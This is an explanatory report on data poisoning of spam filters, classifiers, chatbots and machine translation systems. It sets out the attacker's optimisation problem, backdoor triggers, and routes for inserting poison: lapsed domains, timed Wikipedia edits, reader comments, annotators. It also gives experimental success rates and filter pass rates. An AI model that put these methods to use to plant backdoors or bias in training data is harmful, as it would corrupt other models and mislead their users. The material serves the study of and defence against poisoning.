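# Data poisoning of language models: how false training examples produce wrong translations, chatbot answers and text classifications

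## What is data poisoning, and how does a false example change a model?

Data poisoning is the corruption of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model gives wrong outputs. It can affect any kind of model, but this report covers those that work on language: machine translation systems, chatbots, and classifiers that sort texts into categories such as "positive" or "hateful". Each learns its behaviour from a collection of examples called a training set. Someone who can slip text into that set can change what the model produces without touching its code. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data.

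Wrong examples also enter the training set by accident, such as when a translator misreads a sentence or an annotator picks the wrong category. The model learns from these mistakes just as it would from planted examples, so outsiders often struggle to tell whether an error was deliberate.

### Learning without a test for truth

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. To train it, developers run passages from the training set through it. A program checks the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. These adjustments aim to reduce the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability. If the model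 gave that token a 50% chance, it adds about 0.7 to the loss; if 1%, it adds 4.6. Developers train translation models the same way on sentences paired with their translations, and classifiers on texts paired with labels, the categories people have assigned to them.

The loss measures only how well the model's predictions agree with the training set, not whether the labels are true. If a training set pairs the sentence "the battery died within a week" with the label "positive", the program raises the probability of "positive" for that sentence exactly as it would for a correct label. Correct examples can move the parameters back, but only if the training set has enough of them on the same subject.

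If a product name appears in 10 positive and 10 negative reviews, a model that estimates by counting puts the chance of "negative" at 10/20, or 50%. Adding 20 false negative reviews raises the estimate to 30/40, or 75%, although every honest review is still there. Raising it to 90% would take 80 false reviews in total. If the product had started with 1,000 reviews of each kind, the same 20 fakes would have raised the estimate only to 50.5%. A million reviews of other products would have made no difference, because the model counts only reviews that name this one. A counting model's resistance to poisoning on a subject therefore depends on the amount of honest text about that subject, not on the size of the whole training set.

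### Spam filters, where the idea began

The e-mail filters of the early 2000s really were counting models. A "naive Bayes" filter keeps a tally, for every word, of how many spam messages and how many legitimate messages contain it. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, give the resulting estimate as

$$P(S \mid t) = \frac{P(t \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(t \mid S)\,P(S) + P(t \mid L)\,P(L)}$$

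Here $P(S \mid t)$ is the chance that a message is spam given that it contains the word $t$. $P(t \mid S)$ and $P(t \mid L)$ are the shares of spam and of legitimate messages that contain the word, and $P(S)$ and $P(L)$ are the shares of all mail that are spam and legitimate. The filter multiplies these estimates across the words of a message. Anyone who sends more spam containing $t$ raises $P(t \mid S)$, which makes the filter treat every later message containing $t$ as more likely to be spam.

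Several researchers demonstrated attacks on these filters in 2004. Most of the attacks did not change the filter itself. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), a review by one of those researchers, describes two methods that look for gaps in a filter that has already been trained. The first padded spam with random words, which got 0.04% of the messages through. The second, which took more work, used feedback from 10,000 messages to a single user to find the few words that would get spam past that user's filter.

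Stern and colleagues attacked a spam filter through its training data. They took a public collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages and added to each spam message about a hundred words from the thousand most common in English. A filter trained on the altered collection treated ordinary words as signs of spam. Its precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. In a version that ignored uninformative words, precision fell from 94.5% to 84.5%. The filter still caught all the spam, but based on these figures, the number of legitimate messages that the simpler version rejected rose from roughly 90 to roughly 235.

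They doubted that anyone could do this outside a laboratory. The largest spammers would all have to cooperate, and any who defected would get more of their own mail delivered. Filters with a long history of honest mail would also change slowly, just as 1,000 honest reviews dilute 20 false ones. Graham-Cumming tested a different method, in which 341,700 junk messages got only 101 extra spams delivered, and similarly concluded that poisoning of such filters was real "but either impractical or defeatable".

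*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, showed that attack messages could make the popular filter SpamBayes useless when they formed just 1% of a training set of 10,000 messages. SpamBayes's scoring formula explains how so few could do it. A word that occurs in 20 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in none of 5,000 spams has a raw spam score of 0. After the filter trains on 100 attack messages containing the word, the score is about 0.83. Each attack message held an entire dictionary, 98,568 words in one version, so the scores of nearly all uncommon words rose at once. The messages were also very long. When they made up 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many tokens as all the honest messages together. A poisoning rate, meaning the share of the training set that is poisoned, can therefore be much lower when measured in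 messages than in tokens.

Vassilev and colleagues say the first known poisoning attack took place in 2006 and targeted software that produced signatures for detecting computer worms. But the common-words experiment of 2004 also meets their definition of poisoning.

### What neural networks add to counting

Modern language models are neural networks, which turn words and sentences into lists of numbers and process them all with the same parameters, rather than keeping a separate tally for each word. Training on one example changes these parameters, so it can also change how the model handles texts that share no words with that example. This effect is called generalisation, and it makes the models useful. Large networks also have enough parameters to memorise individual examples, including those with wrong labels, while behaving much the same on other texts.

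*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) shows that poisoned examples can change how a model classifies sentences about a film they never name. The researchers trained a neural classifier to judge film reviews as positive or negative, using 67,439 examples, and added 50 poisoned ones. When the poisoned examples were insults to the film *No Time to Die* labelled "positive", the model classified all 100 negative test sentences about that film as positive. A counting model would have made much the same mistake. The researchers then replaced every token of the title in the poisoned examples, so that none named the film and some were near-nonsense, such as "j flows brilliantly". With 50 of these, the model still classified 49% of the negative test sentences as positive. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 94.8% to 94.7% at most.

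So a developer cannot rely on searching the training set for the name that the model gets wrong. The hidden version was weaker, though, and its effectiveness varied across the three phrases the researchers tried.

### The attacker's problem in one formula

Wallace and colleagues state what a poisoner is trying to do as one optimisation problem inside another. In slightly rearranged form:

$$\min_{D_{\text{poison}}} \; L_{\text{adv}}\Big(D_{\text{adv}};\; \arg\min_{\theta}\, L_{\text{train}}\big(D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poison}};\, \theta\big)\Big)$$

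It is easiest to take from the inside out.

- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.
- $D_{\text{clean}}$ is the training set as it would have been, $D_{\text{poison}}$ is the set of examples that the attacker adds, and $\cup$ means that the developer trains on both together.
- $L_{\text{train}}$ is the developer's loss. The expression $\arg\min_{\theta}$ picks out the parameters that make this loss smallest, in other words the finished model.
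- $D_{\text{adv}}$ is a set of inputs on which the attacker wants a particular result, such as negative sentences about the film.
- $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's loss, which is small when the finished model gives the wrong output that the attacker wants.

The outer $\min$ represents the attacker's search through the possible poisoned examples for those that leave the trained model closest to the desired error. The developer, not the attacker, sets $\theta$ by training the model in good faith.

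*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes solving this two-level problem by alternating between training the victim's model on the current poisoned set and having the attacker revise the set based on the result. This is feasible for a small model, but a neural network would need a full training run for every revision, so attackers approximate the process. Wallace and colleagues replaced the full training run with a single parameter update, and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) treats most other practical methods as rules of thumb for the same problem.

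An attacker can also write poison examples without using mathematical optimisation. In the film experiment, examples that named the film and carried a false label succeeded every time. Optimised examples succeeded only 49% of the time, but they were better concealed.

### Three kinds of poisoning

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by what the attacker wants to go wrong.

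*Indiscriminate poisoning* lowers the model's overall quality. One example is the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, which aimed to make users give up on the filter. Developers can usually notice such attacks because ordinary test scores drop. The attacks also scale badly. The known ones against deep neural networks required control of a large part of the training set, and Cinà and colleagues left open whether they could do serious damage in practice.

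*Targeted poisoning* changes outputs about one name, phrase or subject and leaves the rest intact. In Cinà and colleagues' version of the formula, the attacker tries to keep both parts of the loss low, one for the chosen inputs and one for everything else. After a successful attack, the model therefore still passes a general quality test. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants a customer's spam filter to block a rival's bid, and so sends the customer spam full of the rival's company and product names. With 300 such messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target e-mail changed how the filter classified it in 60% of cases.

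A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word or phrase. The attacker puts the trigger into the poisoned examples together with the desired output, and the model learns to connect the two. Someone must later put the trigger into an input, so *Witches' Brew* (2020), a paper on poisoning image classifiers, places backdoors halfway between poisoning and attacks on finished models. The attacker needs access both during training and during use, but need not know beforehand which inputs to corrupt, since the trigger works on any of them. The trigger should be rare in normal use, or ordinary users will set it off and notice.

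### What falls outside the term

An unintended error is a wrong training example that nobody planted to do harm. Vassilev and colleagues leave such errors out of their taxonomy of attacks. In the formula, these errors belong to $D_{\text{clean}}$, despite its name, and the inner minimisation treats them the same way as the examples in $D_{\text{poison}}$. The data does not reliably reveal intent either. Vassilev and colleagues report a finding that, without extra assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data.

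Other attacks alter the inputs to a model that has finished training. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. In an earlier experiment that Wallace and colleagues recount, adding the meaningless phrase "zoning tapping fiennes" to negative film reviews caused a sentiment classifier to label them positive. The result resembles poisoning, but the model's parameters never changed, and the attacker has to alter every review. A poisoned model can misclassify other people's reviews without the attacker altering them.

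A chatbot can also give a false answer because of a page it reads while answering. Many chatbots use retrieval, in which a program fetches web pages or documents at the moment of answering and adds them to the model's input. Someone who plants a false page where the program will find it can cause a false answer without any training. Vassilev and colleagues list control over such pages separately from control over training data. The repairs differ too, because taking down the page removes the source of the false answer, while a poisoned model stays poisoned until someone retrains or corrects it. Chatbots also make confident false statements that nobody planned. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classes these "hallucinations" as mainly a reliability problem, although it lists noisy training data among the causes.

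Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, put poisoning in the same class as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a finished model to ignore its restrictions, because in both cases data acts on a model. Treating attacks on training as a separate class is more helpful for explaining a wrong output, since it shows where the fault lies.

Some cases test these boundaries:

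- **Every label is true.** The messages that Stern, Mason and Shepherd altered were spam and carried the label "spam". They were still poisoned examples, because the added words were there to change the filter. Conversely, an annotator's slip produces a false label and no poisoning. The test is whether someone falsified or planted the example in order to change the model's outputs.
- **One text does two jobs.** A spam message padded with innocent words slips past a filter, which makes it an adversarial example. The user then marks it as spam, the filter retrains, and the innocent words become suspect. Graham-Cumming records an e-mail security company's warning about this very sequence. At the second step the message has turned into training data, and if the sender wanted that to happen, it is poisoning. A planted web page can go the same way when a chatbot retrieves it this month and a developer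 collects it for the next model's training set.
- **The trigger is an ordinary name.** Any reviewer of *No Time to Die* will type its title, so the attacker has no need to touch the input. By its aim this is targeted poisoning; by its mechanism it works like a backdoor. Both descriptions are right, and what counts in practice is that ordinary users set it off.

Intent is often the hardest part of data poisoning to establish. Cinà and colleagues count Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its users, as a real case of poisoning.

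### Where in training the poison goes in

Developers build a chatbot in stages, each with different data. The first stage, pretraining, uses by far the most. In it, the model learns to predict the next token in text gathered mostly from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens to use computing power most efficiently. Nobody can read that much text, and much of it comes from sites that strangers can edit or buy.

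Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A company might fine-tune a general model on labelled reviews to make a sentiment classifier, as in the film experiment. Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns a language model into an assistant. It typically includes fine-tuning on model answers written by people. Developers then often ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict their choices, and train the assistant to give answers that score well with the second model.

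The smaller sets get more care but are still open to attack, because developers may recruit large numbers of people to write and compare the answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which poisoned human judgements created a backdoor, a single word that made the assistant give answers it should have refused when the word was included in a prompt. They add that poisoning a relatively small portion of the dataset may be enough.

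Later training does not necessarily remove the effects of poisoned examples. Researchers have built backdoored models whose planted behaviour persisted through further fine-tuning and, in some cases, additional safety training. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded pretrained model on clean data may therefore still end up with a poisoned model.

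## How do false examples get into training data?

Programs collect, clean and filter the web text that a chatbot learns from. To plant a false example, an attacker has to get it onto a page that these programs copy, or into a ready-made dataset that a developer trusts.

### From a web page to a training set

Training data usually starts with Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for each step in processing those pages. The developers took 104 Common Crawl snapshots, running to the end of 2024, and used a program to strip out menus, code and layout, leaving plain text. Almost all the later steps removed material.

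| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

The rule-based filters drop pages that come from known spam and adult sites, are too short or too long, are full of symbols or repetition, or are not in English. The developers then remove duplicates, and a small classifier scores each remaining document for quality. They leave out low-scoring documents and may include the best ones up to seven times. About one crawled document in 80 reached the training set.

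None of these steps checks whether a text is true. The rules test its form, and the classifier measures how closely it resembles text that the developers consider good. Deduplication weakens the crudest kind of poisoning, because a thousand identical pages count as one. Repeating high-scoring documents has the opposite effect, because a well-written false page may go into training several times. Other developers follow a similar routine. *CORTEX* (2026) compares its method of preparing web text with four well-known ones and lists deduplication in all five.

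Before a crawler copies a web page, its owner, anyone the site allows to edit or comment, or anyone who buys the site's address after it lapses can falsify the page. The same is true of the bilingual pages from which developers of translation systems collect sentence pairs. Once Common Crawl has saved a page, outsiders can no longer change that copy. From then on, the developer depends on the people who make the tools and the other collections. For example, the *Olmo 3* developers trained the quality classifier on examples of good text from four public collections, including WildChat, which holds real users' conversations with chatbots. Those collections therefore help determine which web pages enter the training data, although a few false sentences in them would hardly change the classifier's scores.

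### Datasets published as lists of links

Before 2023, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the training set and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an outsider could insert a poisoned example. They examined ten image datasets, seven with captions and three with the names of the people shown. Because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, the publishers of such datasets distribute only a list of web addresses with the caption or name for each image. Anyone who trains on the dataset downloads the images from the original sites, sometimes years after the publisher looked at them. By then, some owners have stopped paying for their domain names, and a new buyer can put different images at the old addresses.

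At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 a year on lapsed domains and controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 of 408 million images. To find out whether anyone still downloaded the images, researchers bought six lapsed domains for each dataset and answered every request with "not found". In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases.

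Researchers searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found no sign that anyone had used such a domain to poison training data. The only match belonged to a speculator whose site returned an advertisement for every image.

Six datasets have since added a cryptographic hash for each image. The hash is a short code computed from the image file, and it changes if the file does, so a downloader can discard any image whose hash no longer matches. This blocks the attack but also discards many harmless images, because even resizing an image changes its hash. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. Three datasets that appeared after Carlini and colleagues first released their findings still came without hashes.

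Chatbots are less exposed to this attack because Common Crawl distributes the saved pages themselves, so someone who buys an expired domain can falsify future snapshots but not past ones.

### Wikipedia at the moment of copying

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and other editors often undo malicious changes within minutes. But developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, and if the snapshot program copies an article while it contains a false sentence, the sentence stays in that snapshot even after editors correct the article. Carlini and colleagues showed that the program copied articles in a predictable order, so they could usually predict when it would copy a given article to within about half an hour. Using these predictions and 18 months of records on how quickly editors undid changes, they estimated that an attacker could have placed false text in 6.5% of the articles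 in an English snapshot.

The estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias were often more exposed because the program copied them faster and on a steadier schedule. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely on Wikipedia more heavily than developers of English models do.

Nobody is known to have exploited this weakness on the scale these percentages describe. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its blocking of offenders to keep any real attack well below their figures.

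The researchers told Wikipedia about the problem and suggested two repairs: copying the articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot so that editors had time to correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* announced that snapshots would be published once a month instead of twice, and that a new export would be offered alongside the old one. The new export draws on a table of current article versions that the Foundation updates daily. The Foundation gave stability, not poisoning, as its reason for preferring the new export. Fewer snapshots give an attacker fewer chances, but a program that copies the current version of an article will still copy a false one if nobody has corrected it yet.

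Wikipedia once made up a much larger share of the average training set. It supplied over 75% of the words that trained BERT, an influential language model from 2018, but only 0.04% of the tokens in the main pretraining mix of *Olmo 3*. The second figure slightly understates Wikipedia's influence, because synthetic questions and answers made from it form 3% of the model's second, smaller training stage. Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to the encyclopedia's data, also suggests that developers repeat Wikipedia several times in their training sets.

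### Reader comments

A comment section lets strangers add text to a page without owning the site. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of that text would reach a training set. They broke the question into three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{comments}) \times P(\text{extracted} \mid \text{comments}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{extracted})$$

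The first term is the chance that a crawled page has comments. The others are the chance that the extraction program keeps a planted comment and the chance that the page then passes the filters.

The researchers examined 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead they took the saved copies of these pages and replaced existing comments with invented questions and answers, about 38 words long on average. The extraction program kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Then the pages went through the filters built for *Olmo 3*. The general rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. That comes to 5.5% overall. Deduplication made no difference. Multiplying the three terms gives

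$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. Another team had found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to try

$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000 \text{ pages}$$

This figure includes the pages that have no comments and so take the attacker very little effort. Only about 6,500 of the 190,000 would have a comment section. However, the 3.4% is the share of pages on which comments appear, and many of those sites do not accept text from just anyone. In a separate count of pages with comment systems, about 23% had a form that required no account. It is also impossible to tell from a saved page whether the site runs a spam filter or has a moderator. The true chance of planting a comment is therefore probably lower than the one used in the calculation.

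The filters seldom rejected a page because of the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues did not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted text. The filters judge each page as a whole, so a good article helps a false comment below it pass.

Graf and colleagues also note that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents collected for *Olmo 3*, which is 0.067%. To reach 0.13%, however, an attacker would have to plant a comment on every page in Common Crawl that has a comment section.

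These results depend on one set of filters, which the Allen Institute publishes, and on one extraction program. Large AI companies may crawl and filter differently. The extraction step alone can change the results. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages, used an extraction program set to leave comments out. If that setting works as intended, both the 71.9% and the final figure drop to almost zero.

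### Why advertisements failed

Advertisers also pay to put their own text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty. An advertising network fills a slot only when a visitor's browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it.

The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most of the ad slots now filled, but about three-quarters of them held a separate embedded page whose contents the surrounding page cannot access, so the advertisement still did not become part of the page's text. Only 5.6% of slots contained readable text, and none of it came from advertisers. Two-thirds of it was Google's automatic topic suggestions, and the rest was stray program code.

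### When another model rewrites the page

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poisoned text by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite pages in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents and a meaningless trigger word in 6.7%, but a plain claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting cleans up odd-looking text, so it often leaves in false statements written in ordinary English.

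### What the comments did to a model

For an attack to work, the false examples must get into the training set and then change how the model behaves. To test the second step, Graf and colleagues trained five small language models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, from scratch on web text from the *Olmo 3* collection. They mixed in questions and answers that favoured one name over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They wrote 60 examples for each pair of names and used 40 for training. They used the other 20 to test whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the promoted name than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

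When poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model's score rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on unpoisoned example conversations, as a developer would to make a chatbot, and most of the preference disappeared. The table gives the shift, in percentage points, compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size.

| Parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% poison | Pretrained, 0.1% poison | Fine-tuned, 0.001% poison | Fine-tuned, 0.1% poison |
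|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift after fine-tuning and the largest about 14%. The test used 20 questions for each pair of names, which is too few to conclude much from a remaining shift of two or three points. The researchers also removed the "User" and "Assistant" labels from the poisoned text to make it look more like an ordinary comment. With this text, the largest model shifted by 18.2 points before fine-tuning and ended 0.3 points below the unpoisoned model after fine-tuning.

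At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, larger models shifted more before fine-tuning, perhaps partly because they were trained on more poisoned data. The researchers trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest model received 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

The study tested the effect of poisoned comments separately from their chances of passing the filters. The researchers added the poison to text that had already been filtered, so no filter could remove it. The largest model trained on roughly 52 billion tokens. Even 0.001% of that is 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of the length used in the filtering test. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try some 8 million pages to place that many comments, compared with 190,000 pages to place 250. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens would take a hundred times more than poisoning 0.001%.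 The figure of 250 documents comes from experiments with backdoors, which don't show that 250 comments could change how favorably a model describes Renault.

The study shows that comments can get through one real set of filters, and that enough of them would bias a model before fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues expect the danger to be greater in languages with little text online, where the same number of comments makes up a larger share of the text. The Wikipedia estimates for smaller languages suggest the same.

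### Shared collections and paid annotators

Developers also train on collections that other people have assembled, especially after the main pretraining stage. The second stage of *Olmo 3* used 100 billion tokens from two dozen sources. The sources included Tulu 3, an existing set of example instructions and answers, and worked solutions generated by models from other companies. About 57% of the tokens were synthetic, which usually means that a language model wrote or rewrote them. A false answer from one model can therefore become a training example for another, even if nobody planted it.

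Errors in a shared dataset also spread to datasets made from it. Carlini and colleagues noticed that few people downloaded the largest image datasets whole; most downloaded smaller subsets that someone had selected from them. A fine-tuning set is small enough for a few bad examples to affect the model, as 50 among about 67,000 did in the film-review experiment described earlier.

Sometimes the publisher adds the false examples. In August 2025 a user of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, found an invented question and answer in the downloadable copies of several sites. More turned up in the discussion that followed, *fabricated data in posts xml for multiple all data dumps*. A post in the cooking site's copy recommended leaving milk at room temperature for three days to make cheese, and one in the database site's copy gave advice on a nonexistent version of Microsoft's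 SQL Server. Staff confirmed that the company had added the posts as a "watermark" to discourage reuse, and said it had expected users to spot them. In a note on the *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31*, a volunteer who republishes the copies wrote that the practice began with the June 2025 release and that they had seen no sign of it in the December release.

Whether those posts count as poisoned examples depends on what the company wanted. A watermark is meant to reveal or deter copying, whereas the volunteers who plant false text to spoil training data for AI companies want to change what a model learns. Either way, researchers unconnected to AI companies had to find and remove the invented posts.

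Paid annotators can add false examples directly, because what they enter goes into the training set unless someone checks it. An annotator who only labels texts cannot choose which texts to label, and so would find it hard to target a particular product or person. Annotators who write example answers have much more freedom, as do users if a developer trains on their conversations or ratings. Developers can have several annotators label the same text and keep the majority's choice. This removes one person's false label, whether it was careless or dishonest, but not a mistake that most of them share.

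## How do planted sentences change a machine translation?

A machine translation system learns from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. Developers take many of these pairs from bilingual websites. In 2020 and 2021 a group of researchers, mostly at the University of Melbourne and Facebook, showed how false sentences on such sites could change the translation of one chosen phrase. Members of the same group also did much of the later work, so many of the later papers are not fully independent confirmation.

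### What a system learns from sentence pairs

Training reduces the same kind of loss as in other language models. For one sentence pair it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1},\, x;\, \theta)$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence, say in German, $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of its English translation, and $\theta$ again stands for the parameters. To translate a new sentence, the system produces one English token at a time, choosing each based on the German sentence and the English already produced.

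False examples can tie a wrong English word to a German phrase, or they can make a wrong word seem natural next to certain other English words, almost regardless of the German. The first attack described here used false German-English sentence pairs. The second used only false English text, and its simpler version worked mainly through the English context.

### "Help refugees" becomes "stop refugees"

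In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (2021), Xu, Wang and colleagues took real German-English sentence pairs about helping refugees and changed "help refugees" to "stop refugees" in the English, leaving the German unchanged. After training on a corpus that included the altered pairs, a system translated a German question about what the EU was doing to help refugees in Turkey as "What is the EU doing to stop refugees in Turkey?"

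The same system correctly produced "refugees" in a sentence about human rights and "help" in a sentence about immigrants. The network processes the whole German sentence, so it can learn to translate two words differently when they appear together. The corpus also contained many correct examples of each word by itself, which kept the separate translations correct.

The researchers did not need to know the system's design or parameters. Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, used a model's parameters to craft hidden poisoned examples for a translation system and for film reviews.

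### Getting past the corpus-building software

Developers build a parallel corpus with software that finds pages that are translations of each other, matches their sentences, scores each sentence pair and drops those with low scores. Xu and colleagues tested Bitextor, the program behind ParaCrawl, one of the largest public parallel corpora. They downloaded 48 pairs of German and English news pages from the UN refugee agency, inserted poisoned sentence pairs into their own copies, and set the filter to a strict level.

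Bitextor accepted 35.2% of the poisoned pairs and 42.3% of the same pairs with correct translations, so the poison did not cause most of the rejections. Pairs with sentences of 20 to 30 words were accepted most often, at 47.9% for poisoned pairs and 55.5% for correct ones. For sentences of 50 words or more, the figures were 17.3% and 23.6%. The filter estimates whether two sentences are translations of each other, and a pair with one changed word still looks like a good translation.

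The test began with pages that the software already had, so it doesn't account for the chance that a crawler never saves the page. Faulty sentence pairs that nobody planted are common in web-crawled corpora. *How to Learn in a Noisy World?* (2024) cites an audit of raw ParaCrawl in which 77% of the pairs examined had some fault.

### How many pairs it took

The first experiments used 196,900 German–English pairs from transcripts of talks. None of these pairs contained a translation of "help refugees", so only the poisoned pairs showed the model how to translate the phrase. Xu and colleagues measured the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs on which a model gives the output the attacker wanted. They counted only translations with the exact false phrase. With 16 poisoned pairs, or 0.008% of the corpus, the rate passed 60%.

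A second attack aimed to make the system translate the German for "immigrants" as "illegal immigrants". The researchers first removed the corpus's 33 correct pairs for that word. Success then rose most steeply between 16 and 32 poisoned pairs. These conditions are the easiest for an attacker, but they do occur, because older corpora contain few or no correct translations of a newly known politician's name or a new word, such as "COVID-19" in early 2020.

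The researchers also got systems to add "fraud" before the names of famous people and a fake web address after the names of organisations, using 32 poisoned pairs for each. In another test, they put ten adjectives before "immigrants", and flattering ones worked as well as insulting ones. Adjectives that were rare in the corpus tended to work better (the correlation between frequency and success was −0.47), probably because the system had learned them mostly from the poisoned pairs.

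### Correct and false translations in competition

Xu and colleagues then put correct pairs back into the corpus. With 16 correct pairs for "immigrants", an attacker needed about twice as many poisoned pairs as before to reach a success rate of around 80%.

In the counting model of product reviews described earlier, only the ratio matters, so 16 false examples against 16 true ones give the same estimate as 1,024 against 1,024. But when the researchers raised both numbers together from 16 to 128 to 1,024 in the translation system, the attack succeeded more often, although the ratio stayed at one to one. They do not explain why, but the network probably needs a minimum number of examples before it reliably produces either translation. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a paper on large language models, also suggests that absolute numbers matter,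 though it compares training sets of different sizes, not true examples with false ones.

Xu and colleagues tested whether size protects a system from poisoning by retraining the German–English system that had won a leading translation competition in 2019. Its corpus had 29.6 million sentence pairs, of which 6,356 correctly translated "immigrants". The second column below gives the poisoned pairs as a share of all pairs containing that word. The last column gives the BLEU score, which measures how closely machine translations match human ones on a scale from 0 to 100.

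| Poisoned pairs | Share of pairs with the word | Attack success rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | not measured | 40.7 |
| 512 | 7% | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 14% | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 24% | 53.0% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 39% | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 56% | 96.4% | 40.6 |

The larger corpus helped protect the system, since 512 poisoned pairs had almost no effect. With 2,048 poisoned pairs, the system gave the false translation in over half of the test sentences, even though correct translations still outnumbered false ones by three to one in the training data.

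The experiment may somewhat overstate how effective the attack is. The poisoned pairs and the test sentences came from the same pool, so they probably resembled each other. The researchers had also removed 3,512 correct pairs from the corpus because they appeared in that pool. If all 9,868 original correct pairs had remained, the attack would probably have needed more poisoned pairs.

Even 4,096 planted pairs make up only about one in 7,200 training pairs, but an attacker still has to get them into the training data. At the acceptance rate in the Bitextor test, that would mean publishing around 11,600 pairs. Xu and colleagues thought that even 4,096 would be costly and might take dozens of web pages.

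### Why the quality scores did not move

BLEU compares short runs of words in the machine's output with those in a human translation. Few sentences in a general test contain the attacked phrase, and one wrong word lowers the score only slightly. In the large system, BLEU stayed between 40.4 and 40.8 however much poison the researchers added.

In the smaller system, BLEU rose on sentences about immigrants as the researchers added poisoned sentence pairs. Apart from the added word, these pairs were good translations on the same subject, so the system learned from them. A developer who tests a new source of sentence pairs and checks only BLEU could decide to collect more from it.

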